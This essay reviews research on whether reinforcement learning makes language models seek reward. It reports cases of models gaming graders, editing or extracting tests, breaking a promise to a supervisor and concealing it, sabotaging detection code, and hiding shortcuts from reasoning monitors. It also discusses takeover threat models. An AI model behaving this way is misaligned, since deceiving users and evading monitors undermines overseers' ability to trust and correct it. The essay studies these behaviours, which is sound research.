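| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Happens to like comprehensions | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The model in the last row writes a lot of comprehensions, but the subtraction cancels this out because its beliefs make no difference.

Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points. For the model in the first row, this is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. A style that already appears in 98% of answers has almost no room to increase, so it helps that a rise from 98% to 99% is larger in log-odds than a rise from 50% to 60%. But when a style is very rare or very common, a few answers can change the result a lot.

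The rival was the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or European law. The law was a control, since a model has no particular reason to think about it while writing Python. The researchers also tested these three against one another, to see whether a model had simply become more willing to obey anyone it had read about.

### Checking the method on models with known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please a known party, to check that it didn't point to the grader every time. They gave gpt-oss-120b tasks in which pleasing users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership required different behavior, and told it whom to please. For each party, they kept the attempts that followed the instruction, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing that party looked like the model's own goal, and trained a fresh copy on the result. They then asked each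 of the three trained models whom it tried to please. The model trained to please the grader named the grader 99% of the time, the one trained to please the leadership named the leadership 94% of the time, and the one trained to please users named users 82% of the time.

On a set of short Python tasks, the gap favoured the correct party for all three models. For instance, when the grader's model had to choose between the grader and users over comprehensions, the gap was 81 points in the grader's favour. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method identified two of the three models correctly but showed the users' model leaning slightly toward the grader.

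The researchers attribute this failure to the model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and their training moved the gap toward users on all four sets of tasks but did not always overcome that preference. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing whom a model favours overall. Some documents may also be more convincing than others, which could enlarge the gap in any one model but is less likely to explain a difference between two versions of a model that learned from the same documents.

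Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and the training many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or a poor set-up. They assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and they didn't compare the models broadly before and after. They trained most versions only once. When they repeated one case five times with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the share of comprehensions varied by no more than six points, although the five sets of documents largely overlapped.

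### Models that had learned to cheat on tests

For a more independent check, the researchers used two open models they hadn't trained themselves, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had trained both on coding tasks scored by automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. If they had learned only to edit tests, a grader's preference for comprehensions shouldn't affect their behavior much.

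On the short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before Redwood's training to 86 afterwards, while Kimi K2.5's rose only from 2 points to 15. This agrees with Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general. This supports the argument that updates can strengthen a broad way of thinking along with particular tricks. But these models had trained on tasks where cheating was rewarded, so the result doesn't show that more ordinary training has the same effect.

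### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues studied the commercial training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They took four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that built up the model's abilities, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair.

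They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these placed the programming inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify an airline's compliance report, because the researchers suspected that models think more about grading in ambiguous situations. They scored only the style of the code, regardless of how the model handled the conflict.

Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three rivals. The estimated probability that it had grown rounded to 100% for each rival. The gap changed comparatively little when two of the rivals competed with each other. Later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular.

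The growth was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise. On ethical dilemmas, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users more likely than not declined. On programming exercises the model solved as an agent, the probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival. These exercises resemble a coding agent's everyday work more than most of the other tasks do, so the weak result is a reason for caution about how far the trend extends.

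The trend could also arise because later checkpoints brought up the contents of the documents more often in their reasoning, which gave them more chances to act on a preference they had recalled. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled someone's preference. The gap still grew against every rival, with a probability of at least 99.7%. However, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of the ten ethical tasks.

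The trend also appeared among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. Models that are better at programming may instead associate style more readily with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by making the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but haven't yet done so.

### A promise to a supervisor

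The choice between single and double quotation marks matters little, so the researchers ran a similar experiment on honesty. The new documents described tasks that an agent could finish only by secretly breaking a rule. One copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and another copy learned the reverse.

In the test, the model needs an editing tool to complete a programming task, and needs administrator rights to use it. A supervisor will grant those rights only if the model promises never to use the tool, so the model can't both keep its promise and finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

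| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Beliefs about the grader affected the late checkpoint far more than the early one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the figure of 87% doesn't mean that they persuaded an honest model to lie. Its behaviour changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing had little effect, perhaps because its earlier training had already taught it to expect this.

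The results also show why good behaviour alone is poor evidence that a model is trustworthy. When both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy.

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure, and it considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then worked out that the grader's tests would fail, made the promise, and broke it without telling the user. Højmark and colleagues picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. The overall pattern recurred in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again had little effect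 on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

### Odd and even numbers

A simpler experiment does state the reward in the prompt. In one version, the hint about reward favoured even numbers, and the late o3 checkpoint answered 4 when the user wanted an odd number. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the same task with the numbers reversed, where the hint favours odd numbers and a model that obeys the user gives an even one. Under various wordings of the instructions, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the finished o3.

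A model might follow the hint just because an unexplained detail in a puzzle is usually important. To test this, the researchers changed the hint's label. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the hint when the label was "score" or "grade", but the model didn't pursue the number when the label was "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the idea of earning something. By the end of training, it would even decode and follow a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable.

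The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the instructions called this misaligned and told it not to. That makes it harder to argue that the model was trying to do what the user wanted, but doesn't rule this out. Its reasoning in these cases was long and convoluted, with several layers of speculation about what the testers wanted it to think, so the model could have concluded that they wanted the opposite of what they had written.

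Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late checkpoints were much more alike on a wider set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. The trend seen in the odd-number task and the experiments with trained beliefs therefore doesn't appear in every kind of test.

### Growing talk of reward

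During the same training run, metagaming, or reasoning about oversight from outside the task, also became more common in the model's written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found this increase both in tests of alignment and on difficult engineering tasks.

A narrower measure counted only the attempts in which the model noted that it was in an alignment test. On alignment tests, the share of such attempts rose from 2% to 20.6%. On the engineering tasks it stayed at zero, so the model hadn't begun to suspect an alignment test everywhere.

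The model also reasoned more about reward itself and searched its working environment more often for a grader. It increasingly used words such as "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it. Longer reasoning can't explain all of this, because in the test about falsifying reports, metagaming increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

Yet the model rarely managed to game the reward during this part of its training, and the rate did not rise sharply as its mentions of reward increased. In one test, its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. Metagaming doesn't imply reward-seeking, so its growth is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the experiments that changed the model's beliefs.

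OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, and the effect on metagaming depended on the test:

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying regulatory reports | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Answering a quiz on which a high score prevents the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the test about reports, the model's rate of falsifying also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing about what was being rewarded. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 only before this stage, so their figures don't describe the model that people used.

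### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic has reported similar reasoning in system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions of the model speculating about a grader that nobody had mentioned. One, while adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, listed what "the grader probably checks". Another had to schedule a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. It guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and didn't ask the user about the problem.

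Anthropic inferred from these cases that the model, at that stage, cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. It found no clear examples of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models.

A model might think about a grader without writing anything about it. To look for this, Anthropic took tens of thousands of training episodes, recorded the model's internal activity at fifty random points in each, and used another AI system to translate that activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% figure could be too low, because Anthropic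 sampled only a small part of each episode.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that grader awareness increased during training, was lower in ordinary use, and varied between types of coding task. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog summarizing the card, reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk, and active exploitation in 6%. The 5% for Opus 4.8 is an average over all kinds of training, so the two models' rates aren't comparable.

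Anthropic also weakened the model's internal signals associated with grader awareness, to test whether they affected its behaviour. The model then earned less reward in its training environments and changed how it communicated on coding tasks. This comes closer to measuring reward-seeking than the awareness rates do, because it shows that thinking about a grader influenced the model's behaviour. The changes were mainly in style and presentation, though, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

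According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation group METR reported in June 2026 that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model was clearly trying to exploit the grading process, but we can't tell from the cheating whether it would have behaved differently if it had believed that the grader rewarded something else.

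### Are these models reward optimizers?

The late o3 checkpoint was reward-seeking to a considerable degree by Højmark and colleagues' definition, at least on the tasks they tried. Most of these were short programming tasks, and the evidence that reward-seeking grew comes from a single training run. Whether the checkpoint was also a "reward optimizer" in Turner's sense depends on whether it reliably chose reward over the task.

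The experiments on style can't settle this, because the code does its job in either style. The promise test comes closer, because keeping the promise meant leaving the task unfinished. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it left the task unfinished in 91% of attempts, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. A model devoted to keeping promises would have done the same, but this one broke its promise and completed the task in 87% of attempts when it held the opposite belief. On this task, then, it fits Turner's original definition fairly well.

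It doesn't meet the stricter conditions that Turner set later, which include trying to influence the reward itself. A checkpoint doesn't alter the grader by keeping a promise to please it or by picking an odd number. Redwood's two models learned to edit the tests that determined their reward. But when Højmark and colleagues gave them another opportunity to do so after the belief training, Kimi K2.5 edited the test file in 13% of attempts and gpt-oss-120b in only 2%.

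The experiments also don't show whether o3 valued reward for itself or as a means to something else. Two participants in the discussion of the odd-number task disagreed about this. One argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such obvious gaming, because it would give itself away. The other, who had studied the model, replied that before safety training o3 had little reason to expect bad consequences from getting caught. The second participant doubted that o3 had a hidden long-term goal, since it couldn't yet do long tasks, but concluded that nobody could tell from its behaviour.

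The growth over o3's training suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to its grader. It may have done so by strengthening an idea about AI and reward that the model learned in pretraining, a possibility none of these experiments rules out.

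## What each picture predicts about a trained system

The experiments on o3 were on an existing model, but developers choosing a reward rule have to predict what kind of system it will produce. The two pictures can lead them to expect different behaviour and try different remedies.

### Three outcomes for a health assistant

Byrnes's health assistant, which is rewarded based on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps, is a good test case. The idea comes from a chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, about future agents that learn mostly from their own experience. In their version, the user could also say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward rule in response.

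In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a 2025 reply to the chapter, Byrnes describes ways an AI could score highly under such a rule without helping anyone. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the AI could take it from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to make them sleep longer. User feedback doesn't fix this, because the AI could also force the user to say they were satisfied.

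To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rule gives one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep, leaving heart rate aside. A user who takes good advice walks 9,000 steps and sleeps eight hours, which earns 17 points. A user whom the AI forces to march all day might walk 50,000 steps and sleep five hours, which earns 55. A tracker on a paint shaker that registers 300 steps a minute earns 432 in a day from the steps alone.

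| Outcome | Points per day | Pursuit picture | Reinforcement picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps as intended | 17 | Expected while the AI has no better option | Expected if good advice is what earned reward in training |
| Forces the numbers up | 55 to 432 | Expected once the AI is able to | Expected if pushing the user earned more than advising them, or if the AI came to value the numbers |
| Seizes its reward signal | As many as the computer can store | Expected once the AI can get away with it | Unlikely unless it happened in training or the AI came to value reward |

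On the pursuit picture, the assistant moves to behaviors further down the table as it becomes more capable, with the same aim. On the reinforcement picture, its behavior depends on what it did in training. If it suggested walks and the user walked more, the updates made such suggestions more likely. If it nagged and this worked better, the updates strengthened the nagging, and many rounds of this could end in threats. If it never tried to overwrite its reward, the huge reward for doing so never affected an update.

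Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence for either picture. When Byrnes described the three outcomes in the comments on *Physics of RL*, the essay's writer replied that a reward-seeker could also help as intended. It might keep doing so in new situations if it based its actions on what a good grader would reward there.

The reinforcement picture isn't necessarily more reassuring. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes answers the objection that such algorithms don't literally optimize reward. He agrees that they don't do so perfectly, but argues that an AI can be ruthless without wanting exactly what its reward function specifies. If a supervisor's smile triggers the reward, he expects the AI to end up wanting smiles rather than wanting to be nice, because smiling is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches it more exactly.

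A step count has the same advantages over health, so this argument predicts that the assistant will force the numbers up. Byrnes applies it to agents that choose their actions by reinforcement learning or planning. He leaves out language models because he thinks they still get most of their behaviour from imitating text.

Rewarding steps also treats a means to health as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how bad the results of a small error of this kind can be. In their example, an agent can reach a valuable state only by passing through an unpleasant one, and must then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the valuable state is worth 100 points, the unpleasant one is worth −1, and the cycle takes 100 steps. Each cycle then earns 99 points, or about 1 per step.

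Suppose the designers mistakenly give the unpleasant state a reward of 5. Going round still earns only about 1 per step, so the highest-scoring policy stays in the unpleasant state forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. For the health assistant, this would mean endless exercise that makes no one healthier. The result identifies the highest-scoring policy, but training might not find it.

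### When nobody is scoring, and when the rule changes

Suppose the developers sell the trained assistant with the reward calculation switched off. On the reinforcement picture, it should behave much as before, just as the network with two preference scores kept choosing B. If it pursues reward, its behaviour should depend on whether it thinks anyone is still scoring. An assistant that sought reward for its own sake and was sure that nobody was scoring would have no reason to help or harm the user.

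An assistant that had come to value step counts would be dangerous in a different way. It would try to increase them whether or not anyone rewarded them, so switching off the grader wouldn't stop it from forcing the user to walk.

The pictures also predict different responses to a change in the reward rule. Suppose the user takes up swimming, and the developers start rewarding lengths of the pool instead of steps. A reward-seeker that learns of the new rule should recommend swimming before any update. An assistant with a habit of recommending walks should keep recommending them until enough updates have changed the habit. But an assistant that wants to help would also switch, because the new rule reveals what the user wants. Rewarding something no user would want, such as sleeping 14 hours a day, would be a more informative test.

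Byrnes describes a problem with parts of a reward rule that have never applied. Suppose an assistant's reward includes a large penalty if the user's heart rate reaches a dangerous level, and this never happens in training. In most agents that plan with a learned model, the penalty has no influence on what the agent currently wants. A sufficiently capable agent might delete that part of the rule before it took effect. An agent that wanted reward would also have a reason to delete it, since the penalty could only lower its score. Seeing the assistant delete the penalty would therefore show that it was dangerous, but not which picture was right.

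### Cohen's forecast

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, predict that very advanced agents will seize control of their reward. They consider an idealized agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. People send it a reward to indicate that something about the world is good. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

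The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account for general readers, describes an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The reward could depend on the person smiling or on what the camera registers, and all the agent's experience so far fits both explanations. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the first the distal model of reward and the second the proximal model.

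The agent can compare the two by gluing a photograph of a smiling person over the camera. If the reward keeps coming, the agent has found an easy way to get the maximum reward. It then has a reason to get rid of anyone who might remove the photograph, and to spend ever more energy protecting the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people without enough energy to grow food.

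The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen discusses in a further essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

- The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar world at least as well as people do.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model.
- It can test the two models cheaply.
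- Anything that theory can't rule out is probably possible for an agent with enough ways to act.
- An advanced agent will beat a weaker one at any contest that it's possible to win.

Cohen then adds up the chances of every way people might survive, including laws against such agents and designs that break one of the assumptions. Using figures he considers optimistic, he gets at most 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe if someone deploys human-level AI by 2070.

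None of the six assumptions states that the agent wants reward, but Cohen's essay argues for this claim while defending the first assumption. The Oxford account defines such agents as ones that "pick actions to maximize expected future rewards", like a dog working out how to get treats. A reader who knew only that account could fairly object that it assumes what Turner disputes.

Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and then do more of that. Cohen thinks this amounts to deliberately optimizing reward. Once the agent has a strategy that works so well in new games, he expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too.

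He makes an exception for narrow tasks. An agent that has only seen chessboards can earn a lot of reward just by trying to win at chess, and may never consider that its reward comes from a computer's memory. He expects economically useful agents to be different because they will have to understand the real world, including computers.

The argument is strong for agents that see their reward while they act and have to learn from it, like Botvinick's network with its record of past rewards. It is weaker for a language model trained with GRPO, which never sees the reward and so can't check whether the photograph worked. In the interview, Cohen accepts that agents in some experiments can't correct a mistaken goal because they no longer see any reward, and he expects such agents to be of limited use for that reason. Whether a strategy learned in games carries over to everything else is an empirical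 question. The late o3 checkpoint followed its grader much more on some tasks than on others.

Evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making them aim at it. In the interview, Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only on lives that people have actually lived, so it hasn't had time to adapt anyone to, say, sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance and reject any policy that didn't use them. He therefore expects future algorithms to be much faster than evolution at eliminating policies that don't maximize reward. This would apply to methods that train on simulated situations, whereas REINFORCE and GRPO learn only from the answers they have sampled.

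### Yudkowsky and Bengio

Turner cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a widely read list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, as a forecast that treats reward-seeking as part of the definition of reinforcement learning. In one item that does sound like this, Yudkowsky writes that current methods, so far as they work at all, can only align an AI with functions of its reward and of what its sensors detect. He argues that a powerful AI that optimized any of these would have a reason to kill everyone and keep control of its reward button.

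But Yudkowsky also states, in another item on the same list, that training a system on an exact objective doesn't make the system pursue that objective. He uses the same example as Turner, that people don't pursue genetic fitness. The item about the reward button is best read as a conditional claim that even if training succeeded in giving an AI the goal that the training rewards, the result would be fatal. On this reading, Yudkowsky doesn't assume that trained networks want reward, and his forecast doesn't depend on it.

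Bengio's position is closer to Cohen's. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen, Bengio and others, warns that giving an advanced AI the objective of maximizing its reward, and then withholding reward from it, creates a strong incentive for the AI to remove people from the process. The warning assumes that the AI already has this objective, so something like the video-game argument is needed to show that training would produce such an AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, discusses reward tampering alongside goal misgeneralization, the error that the CoinRun agent made. Its discussion of goal misgeneralization is hard to reconcile with the view that every trained agent wants reward by definition.

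### Changing the reasons and keeping the reward

If a coding model games its tests because it wants reward, the obvious remedy is to repair the tests and detect cheating so that gaming no longer earns reward. If training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded answer, the model's reasons for giving that answer also affect what it learns, so developers could change what it learns without changing any reward.

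Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. For example, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an added instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English, but still in capitals. The instruction already prompted the model to answer in Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

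MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tried this with cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help with research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

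The researchers then repeated the training but told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The tricks were the same in both versions and earned the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The pursuit picture also does little to explain the sabotage, since sabotage earned nothing. The reinforcement picture can explain both results if cheating strengthened a general willingness to do wrong only when it went against instructions.

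*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned to game tests even though the reward was faultless. The researchers gave the model programming problems with instructions that encouraged it to game the tests. They discarded every answer that did so and trained the model on the honest ones, with those instructions removed. Afterwards, the model gamed tests more often than before. The honest answers had contained more reasoning about the tests than usual, and training had strengthened this reasoning along with the honest code.

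Someone who thinks that networks learn to do whatever is rewarded would have predicted less gaming, because training reinforced only honest answers. The network learned by imitating selected answers, which is simpler than the reinforcement learning that companies use, but it resembles an update that gives honest answers a reward of 1 and discards the rest.

Developers who respond to these results by penalizing bad reasoning directly may teach a model to hide its misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. By Google's figures, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize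 what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) had reported a similar effect when the penalty was deliberate. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI included a monitor's judgement of the model's reasoning in the reward, and the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention.

Either picture could explain the model's silence about its shortcuts. A model that wanted reward would have a reason to hide them, but the update could produce the same result without any such motive. Suppose a group of three answers contains a failure that scores 0, a shortcut that the model discusses, which scores 0.5 after the penalty, and a shortcut that it doesn't mention, which scores 1. The average is 0.5, so the update strengthens the unmentioned shortcut, weakens the failure and leaves the discussed shortcut as it was. In either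 case, the penalty makes it harder for developers to see what the model is doing.

### Does gaming spread?

MacDiarmid's result suggests that a model that learns to cheat may become worse in general. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, tested whether this happens when nobody tells the model about the tricks beforehand. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks that the models could game in many ways, and both discovered the tricks by themselves.

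The researchers had designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but the models found one that did. They replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Before gaming a task, gpt-oss-120b often wrote a phrase such as "let's cheat", but the researchers never saw Kimi K2.5 do so.

The gaming spread unevenly to new tasks. The trained models cheated more than the originals at chess against a strong program and on programming problems that could not be solved honestly. In a maze task, they could have searched the files for the reward function and exploited it. They seldom looked, though they succeeded when they did.

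Yudelson and Ivanov used MacDiarmid's six tests to look for broader misbehaviour, such as sabotage and help for malicious users. The scores were close to zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before the training.

They also tried the reverse of inoculation. Partway through training, they began telling the model that gaming the tests was unsafe and completely unacceptable, while still rewarding it for doing so. If permission makes cheating harmless, a prohibition should make it more harmful. The model gamed the tests less for a short time and then returned to its old rate, without ever mentioning the prohibition, and its scores for other misbehaviour didn't change. But the model had already learned to cheat before the prohibition began, and they trained it this way for only about 50 steps. A prohibition from the beginning might have had a different effect.

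Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them. They argue that a general desire for reward should have increased gaming fairly evenly wherever there was a score to exploit. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern from four small test environments, including one where a model could alter its own score. The tricks that models learned in these environments carried over to other tasks "in structured but limited ways".

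The documents may explain the contrast with MacDiarmid's result. A model trained on documents about "reward hacking" may represent it as a single trait and associate it with a bad character, so that cheating strengthens the whole character. A model that finds its tricks one by one may not form that association. But the UK's AI Security Institute also used documents when it repeated MacDiarmid's experiment with open models, and it found broader misbehaviour only in some models and some runs.

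Other explanations are possible. Nearly all of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks involved software, their training may have been too short or poorly tuned, and a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged the models from exploring. The models' personalities are probably not the main reason, because both models do become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code.

The reinforcement picture is compatible with both results but predicted neither. Using it to forecast whether gaming will spread requires knowing which habits are linked in a model, and so far researchers can find this out only by training the model and testing it. The pursuit picture makes a clearer prediction, that gaming will appear wherever it increases reward, and the models that rarely searched the maze's files are evidence against it.

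Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, however, responded strongly when Højmark and colleagues taught it what a grader preferred. These findings are compatible if a model can use information it already has about a grader without trying hard to learn more. Such a model would exploit a scoring rule someone had shown it, but might miss one it had to search for.

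## Teaching the difference between being reinforced and wanting reward

The classroom studies of reinforcement learning don't show whether pupils can tell how training changed a program from what the program now aims at, so they give no direct evidence on how to teach the difference. The closest evidence comes from lessons on natural selection, where students also have to stop explaining a change by what the thing that changed needed or wanted.

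### A course for 127 teachers

In *Explaining “Why” Matters*, Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen (2026) gave 127 American elementary school teachers a short online course on natural selection. All the teachers watched an animated storybook about piloses, an invented species whose noses vary in shape. After their environment changes, piloses with thin noses can reach more food, so they survive and have young more often than the others. Over generations, thin noses become the most common.

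The researchers randomly divided the teachers into three groups, which saw different videos after the story. The control group watched about three minutes on the main points of natural selection, with some general advice to look out for pupils' mistakes. The corrections group watched a ten-minute video that added examples of those mistakes, such as "the animals changed so that they could survive", and explained why each was wrong.

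The remaining group saw the same corrections after about seven minutes on why people make this mistake. The video explained that from early childhood, people favour explanations based on purpose. Such explanations help them make sense of the world, so a wrong answer about evolution can feel right.

One test, given before and after the course, closely resembled the story. Teachers had to explain how the typical body shape of another invented species had changed. The share who expressed a misconception fell from 59% to 24%, and the share who correctly explained the change in terms of the population rose from 32% to 71%. The groups did not differ detectably. Elgamal and colleagues think the storybook alone may have been enough, but they couldn't measure its effect separately because every teacher saw it.

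The other test was less like the story. It had 15 multiple-choice questions about finches and lizards.

| Group | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.02 | 9.14 |
| Corrections | 7.33 | 9.52 |
| Corrections and their cause | 7.86 | 10.71 |

After adjusting for the earlier scores, the teachers who saw corrections and learned why the mistake arises scored 1.67 points higher than the control group. Those who saw only the corrections scored 0.80 points higher than the control group, which could easily be chance. The 0.87-point gap between the two groups that saw corrections could also be chance, since its p-value of 0.14 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.3 to +2.0 points.

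Corrections combined with an explanation of the cause worked better than a brief warning, but the study doesn't establish that the explanation adds anything to the corrections. The average score on the less familiar test rose in all three groups, although Elgamal and colleagues write in their abstract that performance improved only in the group that learned the cause.

That group also watched about 14 more minutes of video than the control group. Elgamal and colleagues reply that extra time should have helped on both tests. This isn't a strong reply, because the test that resembled the story recorded only whether each teacher had a misconception, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The teachers took both tests right after the course, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

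The gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions matters for teaching people about reward. Some of Turner's readers had met colleagues who, when asked directly, agreed that reward needn't be a network's goal, but then reasoned as if it were. A test that only repeats the lesson's example wouldn't reveal this mistake.

### Stories about wanting and needing

The wording of an explanation can also affect what children learn from it. Legare, Lane and Evans (2013), in *Anthropomorphizing Science*, compared stories that explained evolutionary change to children in terms of natural selection, what the animals needed, or what the animals wanted. Stories about needs helped children understand the change correctly about as much as stories about selection did, while stories about wants helped less.

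People usually describe networks in terms of wanting, and explanations of that kind did worst in this comparison. But replacing "wants" with "needs" wouldn't make the explanation of a network correct. A teacher has good reason to avoid saying "it improved because it wanted reward". But a language model may come to aim at a high score, so the teacher has no good reason to rule out "it now wants reward" in advance.

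### Learning when an intuition applies

Teachers can show students how to notice the way of thinking behind their mistakes, rather than correcting particular ones. Hartelt and Martens (2024), in *Influence of self-assessment and conditional metaconceptual knowledge on students' self-regulation*, tested two activities for this with 730 students in German upper secondary schools. Some students did one activity, some did both, and others had lessons that didn't address their intuitions.

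In the first activity, students checked their own explanations of evolution against a list of intuitive and scientific ideas. *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* (Hartelt and Martens, 2024) gives the example of a student who had written that the cheetah "had to change" to become more competitive. The student highlighted "had to" and correctly labelled it goal-directed.

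The other activity taught students when intuitive ideas work and when they don't. A purpose can explain what a person does or why someone made a tool, but usually not why a species changed.

Students who checked their own explanations and students who learned where the intuitions apply both later used more scientific ideas, but only the second group used fewer intuitive ones. That group also got better at spotting misleading wording. Neither group reported being more aware of its own thinking, so the evidence that students noticed their intuitions comes from how they answered. A research brief, *Enhancing Self-Regulation of Intuitive Thinking in The Context of Evolution* (2024), reports that the activities still had benefits at a follow-up test.

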